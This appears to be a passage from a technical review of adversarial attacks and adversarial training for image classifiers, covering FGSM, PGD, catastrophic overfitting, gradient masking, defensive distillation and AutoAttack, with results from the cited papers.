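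*D2R* (2025) also combines KL divergence with squared error, on the grounds that the divergence is sensitive to small changes in probability while squared error measures the overall deviation. It uses a second network to guide the one being trained.

Other defences take the reference prediction from a different network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes adversarially robust distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the predictions of a "teacher" that has already had adversarial training, and the divergence between them is computed on inputs that include adversarial examples. If an attacker maximised the student's divergence from the teacher's prediction on the clean image, the derivative at the logits would start at $p_{\text{student}}(x) - p_{\text{teacher}}(x)$. This is zero only if the two networks agree exactly on that image,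 so a single FGSM step would usually have a nonzero gradient.

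## Training on one-step attacks and the move to many steps

FGSM takes little enough computation that one can attack the network at every training update and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues hoped that this would remove much of the network's vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. They pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can in principle be nearly constant around each training image and still give different classes different outputs, but that ordinary training does nothing to encourage this.

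### The first adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an even mixture of clean and attacked images:

$$\tilde{L}(x, y) = \alpha\, L(x, y) + (1 - \alpha)\, L\big(x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)),\, y\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.5 .$$

The attack uses the network's current weights, so the perturbations change as the network learns. For logistic regression, where the worst perturbation lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the attacked term becomes

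$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)}\big) .$$

Adversarial training resembles $L_1$ regularisation, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss, but its penalty is inside the exponential in the loss, so it fades once the classifier has a comfortable margin. The difference mattered in practice. An $L_1$ coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer of a maxout network was too strong and left the training error above 5%, whereas adversarial training worked well at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

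On MNIST, adversarial training of a large maxout network lowered the error on clean test images from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. The error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. As controls, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise. The error under FGSM was 86.2% after training with $\varepsilon$ randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and 90.4% after training with uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Because the effects of random changes mostly cancel, noise rarely produces a difficult training image.

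These tests used only FGSM, the attack that the network had trained on. Perturbations computed on the original, undefended network gave the adversarially trained network an error of 19.6%, slightly more than the 17.9% from perturbations computed on its own weights. This is a little odd, because an attack normally works better when it uses the gradient of the network being attacked.

### One step and many steps on ImageNet

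In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied the idea to Inception v3, a large network for ImageNet. They replaced half of the 32 images in each batch with attacked versions. Their one-step attack moved each image towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. They drew $\varepsilon$ at random for each image, up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, because networks trained with a fixed $\varepsilon$ became robust only to that value.

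To test the result, they used stronger attacks that repeat the one-step update. The basic iterative method starts at the clean image and takes small steps of size $\alpha$, computing a new gradient each time:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big) .$$

If a pixel has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the clipping returns it to the edge of the allowed range. Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps with $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 16$. The targeted version steps towards the least likely class.

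| Attack at $\varepsilon = 16$ | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, one-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under the one-step attack by 44 percentage points but barely changed it under the iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, which took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

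### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found something stranger when they trained and tested with ordinary FGSM, which uses the true label. The network classified the attacked images more accurately than the clean ones:

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | $\varepsilon = 2$ | $\varepsilon = 4$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
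| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

They called this label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label in a simple, predictable way, so the perturbation carries information about that label. For the four-pixel classifier, the signs of the perturbation are $(-,+,-,+)$ if the true class is 1, $(+,-,+,-)$ if it is 2 and $(+,+,+,-)$ if it is 3. A network that learned to recognise these patterns could recover the label from the perturbation alone.

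The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues found that the MNIST classifier from 2014 had leaked labels too, but at most 79 out of 10,000, too few to stand out among the errors the attack caused.

They therefore advised against testing robustness with one-step attacks that use the true label. A tester can instead use the label the network predicts, or maximise the divergence from the predicted distribution, as in virtual adversarial training. For training, they recommended targeted one-step attacks. In a shorter training run, networks trained on FGSM with the true label scored 83.2% under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 16$. Those trained on FGSM with the predicted label scored 40.0%, and those without adversarial training scored 36.7%. The gap between the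 first two scores is surprisingly large, because both attacks produce the same perturbation for any image the network classifies correctly. The gap suggests that leaking accounted for much of the apparent robustness.

### Gradient masking

Label leaking can't explain why the main ImageNet network failed against iterative attacks, since that network was trained on the least likely class. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined the same network and found a more general problem. One-step training minimises the loss only at the point the attack reaches, which may not be the worst point in the box. The training loss can be equally low whether the network resists every allowed perturbation or has a loss surface that bends so sharply near each image that the gradient there leads to a harmless point.

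Tramèr and colleagues called the bent surface a degenerate minimum. It is a form of gradient masking in which the gradients point in unhelpful directions even though they are not small. In the sigmoid networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked, the gradients were small because the output was almost flat. The adversarially trained network's gradients had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary Inception v3. On the ordinary network, the one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found, but on the adversarially trained network it achieved only 7%. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and many-step perturbations was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one.

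If the misleading curvature is confined to the immediate neighbourhood of the image, an attacker can get past it by moving a little way at random before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues spent part of the budget, $\alpha$, on such a move:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\text{sign}(r), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x', y)\big),$$

where $r$ is Gaussian noise. With $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$ and the least likely class as the target, this raised the adversarially trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%, still with a single gradient computation. An attack that took two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. On the ordinary network the order was the other way round, with 86.3% for two gradient steps and 80.0% for a random step followed by one gradient step.

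Training on the randomised attack did not solve the problem. A small MNIST network trained this way was over 90% accurate against that attack but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues had more success training on perturbations computed on other, fixed networks, because the network in training cannot weaken an attack that does not depend on its weights. This reduced the masking and helped against perturbations transferred from unseen networks, but iterative attacks that used the trained network's own gradients still succeeded.

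### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the objective that one-step training only approximates:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, y;\, \theta) \Big] .$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, then no perturbation within the budget can fool the network, whichever method an attacker uses. FGSM solves the inner problem for a linear loss. For a loss that bends, Mądry and colleagues used PGD:

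```
1.  δ = random value between -ε and ε for every pixel
2.  repeat for the chosen number of steps:
        g = derivative of the loss at x + δ with respect to the image
        δ = δ + α · sign(g)
        δ = clip(δ, -ε, ε)
        δ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1) - x
output: x + δ
```

The loop is the basic iterative method with a random start added. Adding a fifth pixel to the four-pixel example shows why the start can matter. Suppose the pixel's weights on the three logits are 0, 1 and −3, with a constant that keeps the starting logits at 1.5, 1.0 and 0. The loss derivative for this pixel is $0.332 - 3 \times 0.122 = -0.034$, so FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ darkens it, and the total loss rises to 1.084. Brightening it would give 1.092. Taking smaller steps from the clean image doesn't help, because darkening the pixel makes its derivative more negative. But if the attack starts with this pixel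 brightened by 0.05, the derivative is +0.034, and the steps lead to the corner where the loss is 1.092.

Both corners in this example are local maxima with almost equal losses. Mądry and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly even though the maxima were far apart. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies only on gradients of the loss.

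The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed and differentiates the loss at the attacked image. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the perturbation is an exact maximiser and the loss is smooth. Neither condition strictly holds for these networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

On MNIST, training used 40 steps of size 0.01 at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The network was 98.8% accurate on clean images, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the test suite, which ran 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. On CIFAR-10, training used seven steps of size 2/255 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Networks trained on FGSM at these budgets had no robustness to PGD. Training on FGSM worked better at small budgets, because the loss is then often close to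 linear across the whole box.

A small network trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, although it could learn the task well from clean images. Separating the boxes of allowed perturbations around the images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves, so Mądry and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider.

### The return of FGSM

A PGD attack with $N$ steps adds $N$ forward and backward passes to every weight update. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to a single step and changed where it starts. Each update draws a uniformly random perturbation from the box, takes one sign step of size $\alpha$ from there and clips the result to the budget. They tested CIFAR-10 networks at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

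| Training attack | Clean | Robust (PGD) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, $\alpha = 8/255$ | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, $\alpha = 10/255$ | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, $\alpha = 16/255$ | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

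FGSM training produced real robustness, at least on small networks. Wong and colleagues used MNIST classifiers small enough to check exactly and computed the share of test images with no adversarial example within $\varepsilon = 0.1$. This share was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

Their claim that FGSM training is as effective as PGD training is too strong for CIFAR-10. FGSM training did as well as the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for a different network, but PGD training in the same setup was 4.6 points better. Using one step instead of seven also made training less than three times faster, which is a small part of the total speedup. Reaching 45% robust accuracy took 4,966 minutes with the original PGD code, 17.5 minutes with PGD and two standard speedups (a learning rate that rises and then falls, and half-precision arithmetic), and 6.3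 minutes with FGSM and the same speedups. On ImageNet at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, the one-step method reached 43% robust accuracy in 12 hours on four graphics cards, compared with about 50 hours for the best earlier method.

The two zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Training goes well for many epochs (passes through the training set), and then robust accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero, while the network still resists FGSM. They suggested that this had caused earlier attempts at FGSM training to fail. As a partial remedy, they checked PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopped when it dropped.

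### Why the collapse happens

Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by spreading the training examples throughout the box, since FGSM from the clean image only produces perturbations at the corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by training with ten-step PGD and then moving every perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Training only on corners was evidently enough, provided the attack found the right ones.

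They proposed instead that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation smaller. A pixel that starts near $+\varepsilon$ and steps downwards ends up well inside the box. For $d$ pixels and a step size of up to $2\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square length of the perturbation is

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 - \tfrac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}} .$$

At $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$, the step size that Wong and colleagues recommended, this length is $0.89\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, as if every pixel had moved by about 7/255 instead of 8/255. At $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$, the setting where training collapsed, it is exactly $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, because a step that long carries every pixel to the edge of the box wherever it started. A linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances, so a slightly smaller perturbation keeps FGSM reliable for longer.

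If this is right, the random start is unnecessary. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with plain FGSM at a step of 7/255 and got 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM at the full step of 8/255, all with early stopping. Plain FGSM training worked up to $\varepsilon = 6/255$. Training with the random start worked up to 9/255, but its robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

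To track the collapse, they measured the cosine between the input gradient at an image and at a random point in the box around it. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear there and near 0 if the gradients are unrelated. Around epoch 23 of one FGSM run, the cosine fell sharply, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM. The collapse also occurred in a network with only one convolutional layer, where a single filter could be enough to make the loss strongly nonlinear near an image.

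The paper's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty that keeps the two gradients aligned. It prevented the collapse even at large perturbation budgets, but it requires much more computation because each weight update must differentiate through the input gradients.

### What one-step training costs now

Many other remedies followed, usually tested with different networks and training schedules. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods and used each one to train networks under the same conditions, without extra data. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of their CIFAR-10 results over three runs at $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

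| Training method | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM (stronger noise, which may exceed the budget) | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 s |
| ELLE (penalises a nonlinear loss) | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 s |
| LIET (removes label information during training) | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 s |
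| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s |

Plain FGSM scores above zero because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, which amounts to early stopping. They conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on the comparison. The one-step methods all averaged their weights during training, so the fair comparison is with PGD that also uses weight averaging. LIET comes within half a point of that version with 37% of the training time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, LIET was slightly ahead, at 19.88% to 19.77%.

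ELLE's average obscures a collapse in one run, since two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce exactly that mean and standard deviation. Selecting checkpoints by PGD accuracy did not reveal the failure, because the method still averaged 47.19% under 50-step PGD. The ranking of the successful methods also depends on the attack. LIET is more accurate than PGD training with weight averaging under 50-step PGD, 55.97% to 54.17%, but less accurate under AutoAttack. This counts against the conjecture that PGD is close to the strongest gradient-based attack.

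### Explanations and remedies since 2025

A thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), traces the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, whose loss is lower after the attack than before it. A few appear before robustness falls, and penalising them prevented the collapse in the thesis's experiments. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely forgets features shared between classes. This is a correlation, so the forgetting could as easily be a result of the collapse as its cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. In this account, the FGSM perturbation acts as the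 trigger, much as it does in label leaking.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network against attacks of different sizes. After training at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the network did well under FGSM at 6/255 but badly at 2/255. It had learned to resist perturbations of roughly the size it trained on, but smaller ones could still fool it. They call this epsilon overfitting and describe it as previously overlooked, although Kurakin and colleagues had drawn $\varepsilon$ at random in 2016 for much the same reason.

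Their method, SORA, adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss. Let $g$ be the gradient where the step begins, $p = \text{sign}(g)$ its sign, and $g'$ the gradient after a step of size $\alpha_0$. The slope along the step changes from $\|g\|_1$ to $p \cdot g'$. If the loss is quadratic along this line, it peaks at a step size of

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v}, \qquad v = \frac{p \cdot g'}{\|g\|_1} .$$

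With $\alpha_0 = 0.02$, a slope that has halved gives $v = 0.5$ and a peak at 0.04. If the slope has fully reversed, $v = -1$ and the peak is at 0.01. A full step of 8/255, or 0.031, would then reduce the loss below its starting value, producing an abnormal adversarial example. Training already computes $g$, and extending the backward pass for the weight update one layer further, to the input, gives $g'$ with almost no extra computation. SORA therefore uses a running average of $v$ from earlier batches, and draws each pixel's step at random between 0 and $\alpha^*$. The cosine between $g$ and $g'$ can also serve as a warning, since in one FGSM run it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

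On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest permitted step almost throughout, so adjusting the step size made little difference. The adjustment mattered on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, where robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.42% for FGSM, 1.90% for N-FGSM, 1.89% for a method that penalises abnormal examples, and 35.54% for SORA. The gaps were much smaller on ImageNet-100, where N-FGSM reached 15.52% and SORA 18.56%. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the older methods and found none that worked on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets. A method that is stable on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail completely on other datasets.

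*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracks the collapse through the network's weights. Pan saved the current weights and their running average every 100 batches of an FGSM run. Between two consecutive checkpoints, the current weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44–46% throughout. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss never changed by more than 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by 69–77% in relative terms. If the loss is that flat, gradient descent can do very little to correct the drift. This fits the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described, since in both accounts a robust network and a masked one can have similar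 one-step losses.

As a remedy, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. With a threshold of 10 points, one run reset an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and its final accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.94% instead of 50.61%. Resetting is not enough for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too. Pan therefore combines resetting with a loss that keeps the outputs for clean and attacked images close together.

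The combined method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, the best results among the one-step methods in the benchmark. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 for PGD training and 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest of the faster methods. The resets helped only on CIFAR-10, where two of four runs collapsed without them and none did with them. No run on the other two datasets triggered a reset. Pan calculates that, with only four runs, the true failure rate with resets could still be as high as 53%. The check that triggers a reset would also have missed one of the collapses, because PGD accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on the test set disappeared.

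## Why attacks with full access can still fail

An attacker who knows every parameter of a network can still get a misleading gradient, as happens with networks that collapse during one-step adversarial training. This can also happen with networks that never had adversarial training. If a prediction is very confident, the computer may round the cross-entropy gradient to zero, and even the perturbation that maximizes the loss may not change the predicted class.

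### Saturation and rounding

At the logits, the cross-entropy gradient is $p - e_y$, so every entry shrinks towards zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. With two classes, $p_y$ depends only on the gap $d = z_y - z_{\text{other}}$:

$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad \nabla_x L = (1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x (z_{\text{other}} - z_y), \qquad 1 - p_y \approx e^{-d} .$$

The factor $1 - p_y$ is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. This shrinking, known as saturation, does not affect FGSM in exact arithmetic, because the gradient's signs stay the same.

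Most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. Once the gap $d$ exceeds $24 \log 2 \approx 16.6$, $e^{-d}$ falls below $2^{-24}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, and the computer rounds $1 + e^{-d}$ to exactly 1. The computed $p_y$ is then exactly 1 and $1 - p_y$ is exactly 0. Floating-point numbers are spaced much more finely near zero, down to about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so $e^{-d}$ itself becomes zero only when the gap is a little over 103.

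| Gap | Exact $1 - p_y$ | Computed entry for the true class | Computed entry for the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $-4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 20 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 120 | $7.7 \times 10^{-53}$ | 0 | 0 |

Between gaps of about 17 and 103, the computed gradient keeps the term that raises the other class's logit but loses the term that lowers the true one, which can change its signs. For example, the first two classes of the four-pixel classifier have weights $(2, -1, 2, 0)$ and $(-1, 2, 0, 1)$. With only these two classes, multiplying all the weights by 40 leaves every image's label unchanged but increases the gap at the starting image from 0.5 to 20. The exact gradient is proportional to $(-3, 3, -2, 1)$ and the computed one to $(-1, 2, 0, 1)$, so FGSM does not change the third pixel. With $\varepsilon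 = 0.06$, the correct signs would reduce the gap from 20 to −1.6 and cause an error, but the computed signs reduce it only to 3.2. Multiplying the original weights by 240 instead makes the gap 120. Every computed derivative is then zero, and FGSM returns the original image.

Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, describe the same limit at the end of a targeted attack. Once the target class has nearly all the probability, the gradient vanishes, and taking its sign does not help the attack progress. They treat any derivative below about $10^{-8}$ as zero in 32-bit arithmetic. That is roughly right for the target class's derivative, which is computed by subtracting from 1, but the derivatives for the other classes keep their signs at far smaller values.

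### Defensive distillation and the margin loss

Defensive distillation, a defence from 2016, shows how convincing this failure can look. It divides the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

The defender trains a network at a high temperature $T$, records its predicted probabilities for the training images, and trains a second network with the same architecture to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. After training, the second network runs at $T = 1$. In the original experiments on MNIST, the attack's success rate was 91% when the training temperature was 1, 24% when it was 5, and 0.5% when it was 100.

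Carlini and Wagner explained this result in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The second network learns logits about 100 times larger than usual so that its predictions stay confident after the division by 100. At $T = 1$, the logits are no longer divided and remain that large. The average sum of their absolute values was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one. Most gradients therefore rounded to zero, and the L-BFGS attack stopped immediately. Dividing the logits by 100 again was enough to make the attack work.

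Distillation still protected against FGSM after this division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. But FGSM was a weak targeted attack even on ordinary networks. When Carlini and Wagner used whatever $\varepsilon$ worked best, it reached a randomly chosen target for only 42% of MNIST digits and 51% of CIFAR-10 images.

Their own attack replaces cross-entropy with a margin loss, computed directly from the logits. For a target class $t$, the attacker minimises

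$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big) .$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the loss stops falling as soon as the target has the largest logit. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds all others by $\kappa$. In the untargeted version, the attacker maximises $\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$. The gradient of this objective with respect to the logits is +1 for the strongest wrong class, −1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, however confident the network is. On the two-class classifier above, this objective gives FGSM the correct signs at every scale.

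For an $L_2$ attack, Carlini and Wagner put this loss into a penalty objective like Szegedy's, $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x + \delta)$. They write the perturbed image as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ and optimise over $w$, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST, two of which differ only in whether they measure the margin between logits or between probabilities. With random targets, the logit margin led to an adversarial example every time, whereas the probability margin did so 44% of the time. This suggests that the softmax causes the failures. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, but it reached every target, with perturbations about a quarter larger than those from the logit margin. They attribute its weakness to its gradient, which averaged about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ near the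 adversarial one. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large by the end.

Against networks distilled at $T = 100$, the new attacks succeeded on every image, whether they limited the number of changed pixels, the $L_2$ distance or the $L_\infty$ distance. For random targets, distillation raised the average $L_2$ distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but 0.60 is still a root-mean-square change of less than 3/255 per value. On MNIST, the correlation between the temperature and the distance was only −0.05. The attacker did not need the distilled network's gradients. Examples that an ordinary network misclassified by a wide enough margin, set by $\kappa = 40$, always fooled the distilled network too.

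### The difference-of-logits ratio and AutoAttack

The size of the margin loss depends on the scale of the logits, which varies between networks. Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), proposed a loss that removes the scale. Their difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) is

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} ,$$

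where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. It is negative for a correct prediction and positive for a wrong one. Multiplying all the logits by a positive number leaves it unchanged. Logits of 1.5, 1.0 and 0, with class 1 as the true class, give −0.33, and so do logits of 150, 100 and 0. The cross-entropy loss for the same two sets of logits is 0.604 and about $2 \times 10^{-22}$.

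Because of the denominator, the attack can also increase the ratio by lowering the third class's logit, although this does nothing to make the second class overtake the first. For logits of 1.5, 1.0 and 0, the derivatives of the ratio with respect to each logit are −0.444, 0.667 and −0.222.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

- APGD-CE runs Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss.
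- APGD-T runs Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the ratio loss, trying several wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary instead of maximising a loss within a fixed budget.
- Square Attack changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps the changes that help, using only the model's outputs.

The first three attacks need gradients. Square Attack uses random search instead, and is included partly to detect defences that make gradients uninformative without making the model robust. Random search is less efficient than gradient-based attacks when gradients are informative.

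### Rescaling the logits instead

Yu, Xu and colleagues keep cross-entropy in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, but rescale the logits first:

$$L_{\text{rescaled}}(z, y) = L\Big(\frac{t\,z}{\Delta},\, y\Big), \qquad \Delta = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)} .$$

The attacker treats $\Delta$ as a constant when differentiating. After rescaling, the two largest logits always differ by exactly $t$, so the gap stays far below 17. A 2023 version of the loss fixed $t$ at 1. The new version recomputes $t$ at every step to maximize the useful part of the gradient relative to the worst possible rounding error.

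For a correctly classified image, this means maximising $\frac{t}{\Delta}(1 - p_y)$, with $p_y$ computed from the rescaled logits. With two classes, this is proportional to $t/(1 + e^t)$, which has a maximum of 0.278 at $t = 1.28$ and equals 0.269 at $t = 1$. With ten classes and the nine wrong classes tied, the maximum is at $t = 2.10$, and $t = 1$ gives 70% of it. The choice of $t$ should therefore matter much less than the rescaling itself.

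Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on 30 defended networks. The table shows the accuracy that remained on six of them, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The $L_\infty$ budget is $\varepsilon = 0.3$ for MNIST and $8/255$ for the others.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | Ratio | Rescaled, $t = 1$ | Rescaled, best $t$ | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
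| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| FGSM from a random start, CIFAR-10 | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MMA training, CIFAR-10 | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation, CIFAR-100 | 33.09% | 30.74% | 31.13% | 29.32% | 29.28% | 28.86% |
| PGD training, MNIST | 93.06% | 93.19% | 93.63% | 93.08% | 93.07% | 90.85% |

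The most dramatic result is in the first row, where the network seems to keep almost all of its 81.3% clean accuracy under cross-entropy, but every loss based on differences between logits cuts its accuracy to 45% or less. The rescaled loss with the best $t$ was stronger than cross-entropy, the margin and the ratio on 28 of the 30 networks. The exceptions were neural level sets, where the plain margin was slightly stronger, and the PGD-trained MNIST network, where cross-entropy was stronger by a hundredth of a point, so Yu and colleagues are wrong to write that their loss always beats cross-entropy. The ratio loss was weaker than the plain margin on all 30 networks. A better loss is not always enough. With MMA training, which varies the training budget from image to image, AutoAttack found errors on another 7% of the images.

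Yu and colleagues attribute the gains to smaller rounding errors, but this is doubtful for the networks where the gain is only two or three points. Even at a logit gap of 10, where $p_y$ is 0.99995, rounding changes the true class's entry by about 0.2% at most. Rescaling also changes how the attack weights the wrong classes. For logits of 1.5, 1.0 and 0, ordinary cross-entropy gives class 2 a weight 2.7 times that of class 3, and the rescaled loss with $t = 1$ raises this ratio to 7.4. This focuses the attack on the closest wrong class and could help even without rounding errors. Running ordinary cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would distinguish the two explanations, because it would fix the rounding without changing the weights.

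### A higher loss without an error

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre et al., 2023) points out that an image might still be classified correctly even if the attacker finds the exact maximum of the cross-entropy loss. With ten classes, one perturbation might give the true class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is correct, and the loss is 2.21. Another perturbation might give the true class 0.49 and one rival 0.51. The prediction is then wrong, but the loss is only 0.71, so an attacker maximizing the loss would choose the first perturbation.

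They also construct a small classifier for which this happens. It has two inputs, three classes and logits of

$$z = (-x_2,\; -x_1,\; x_1) .$$

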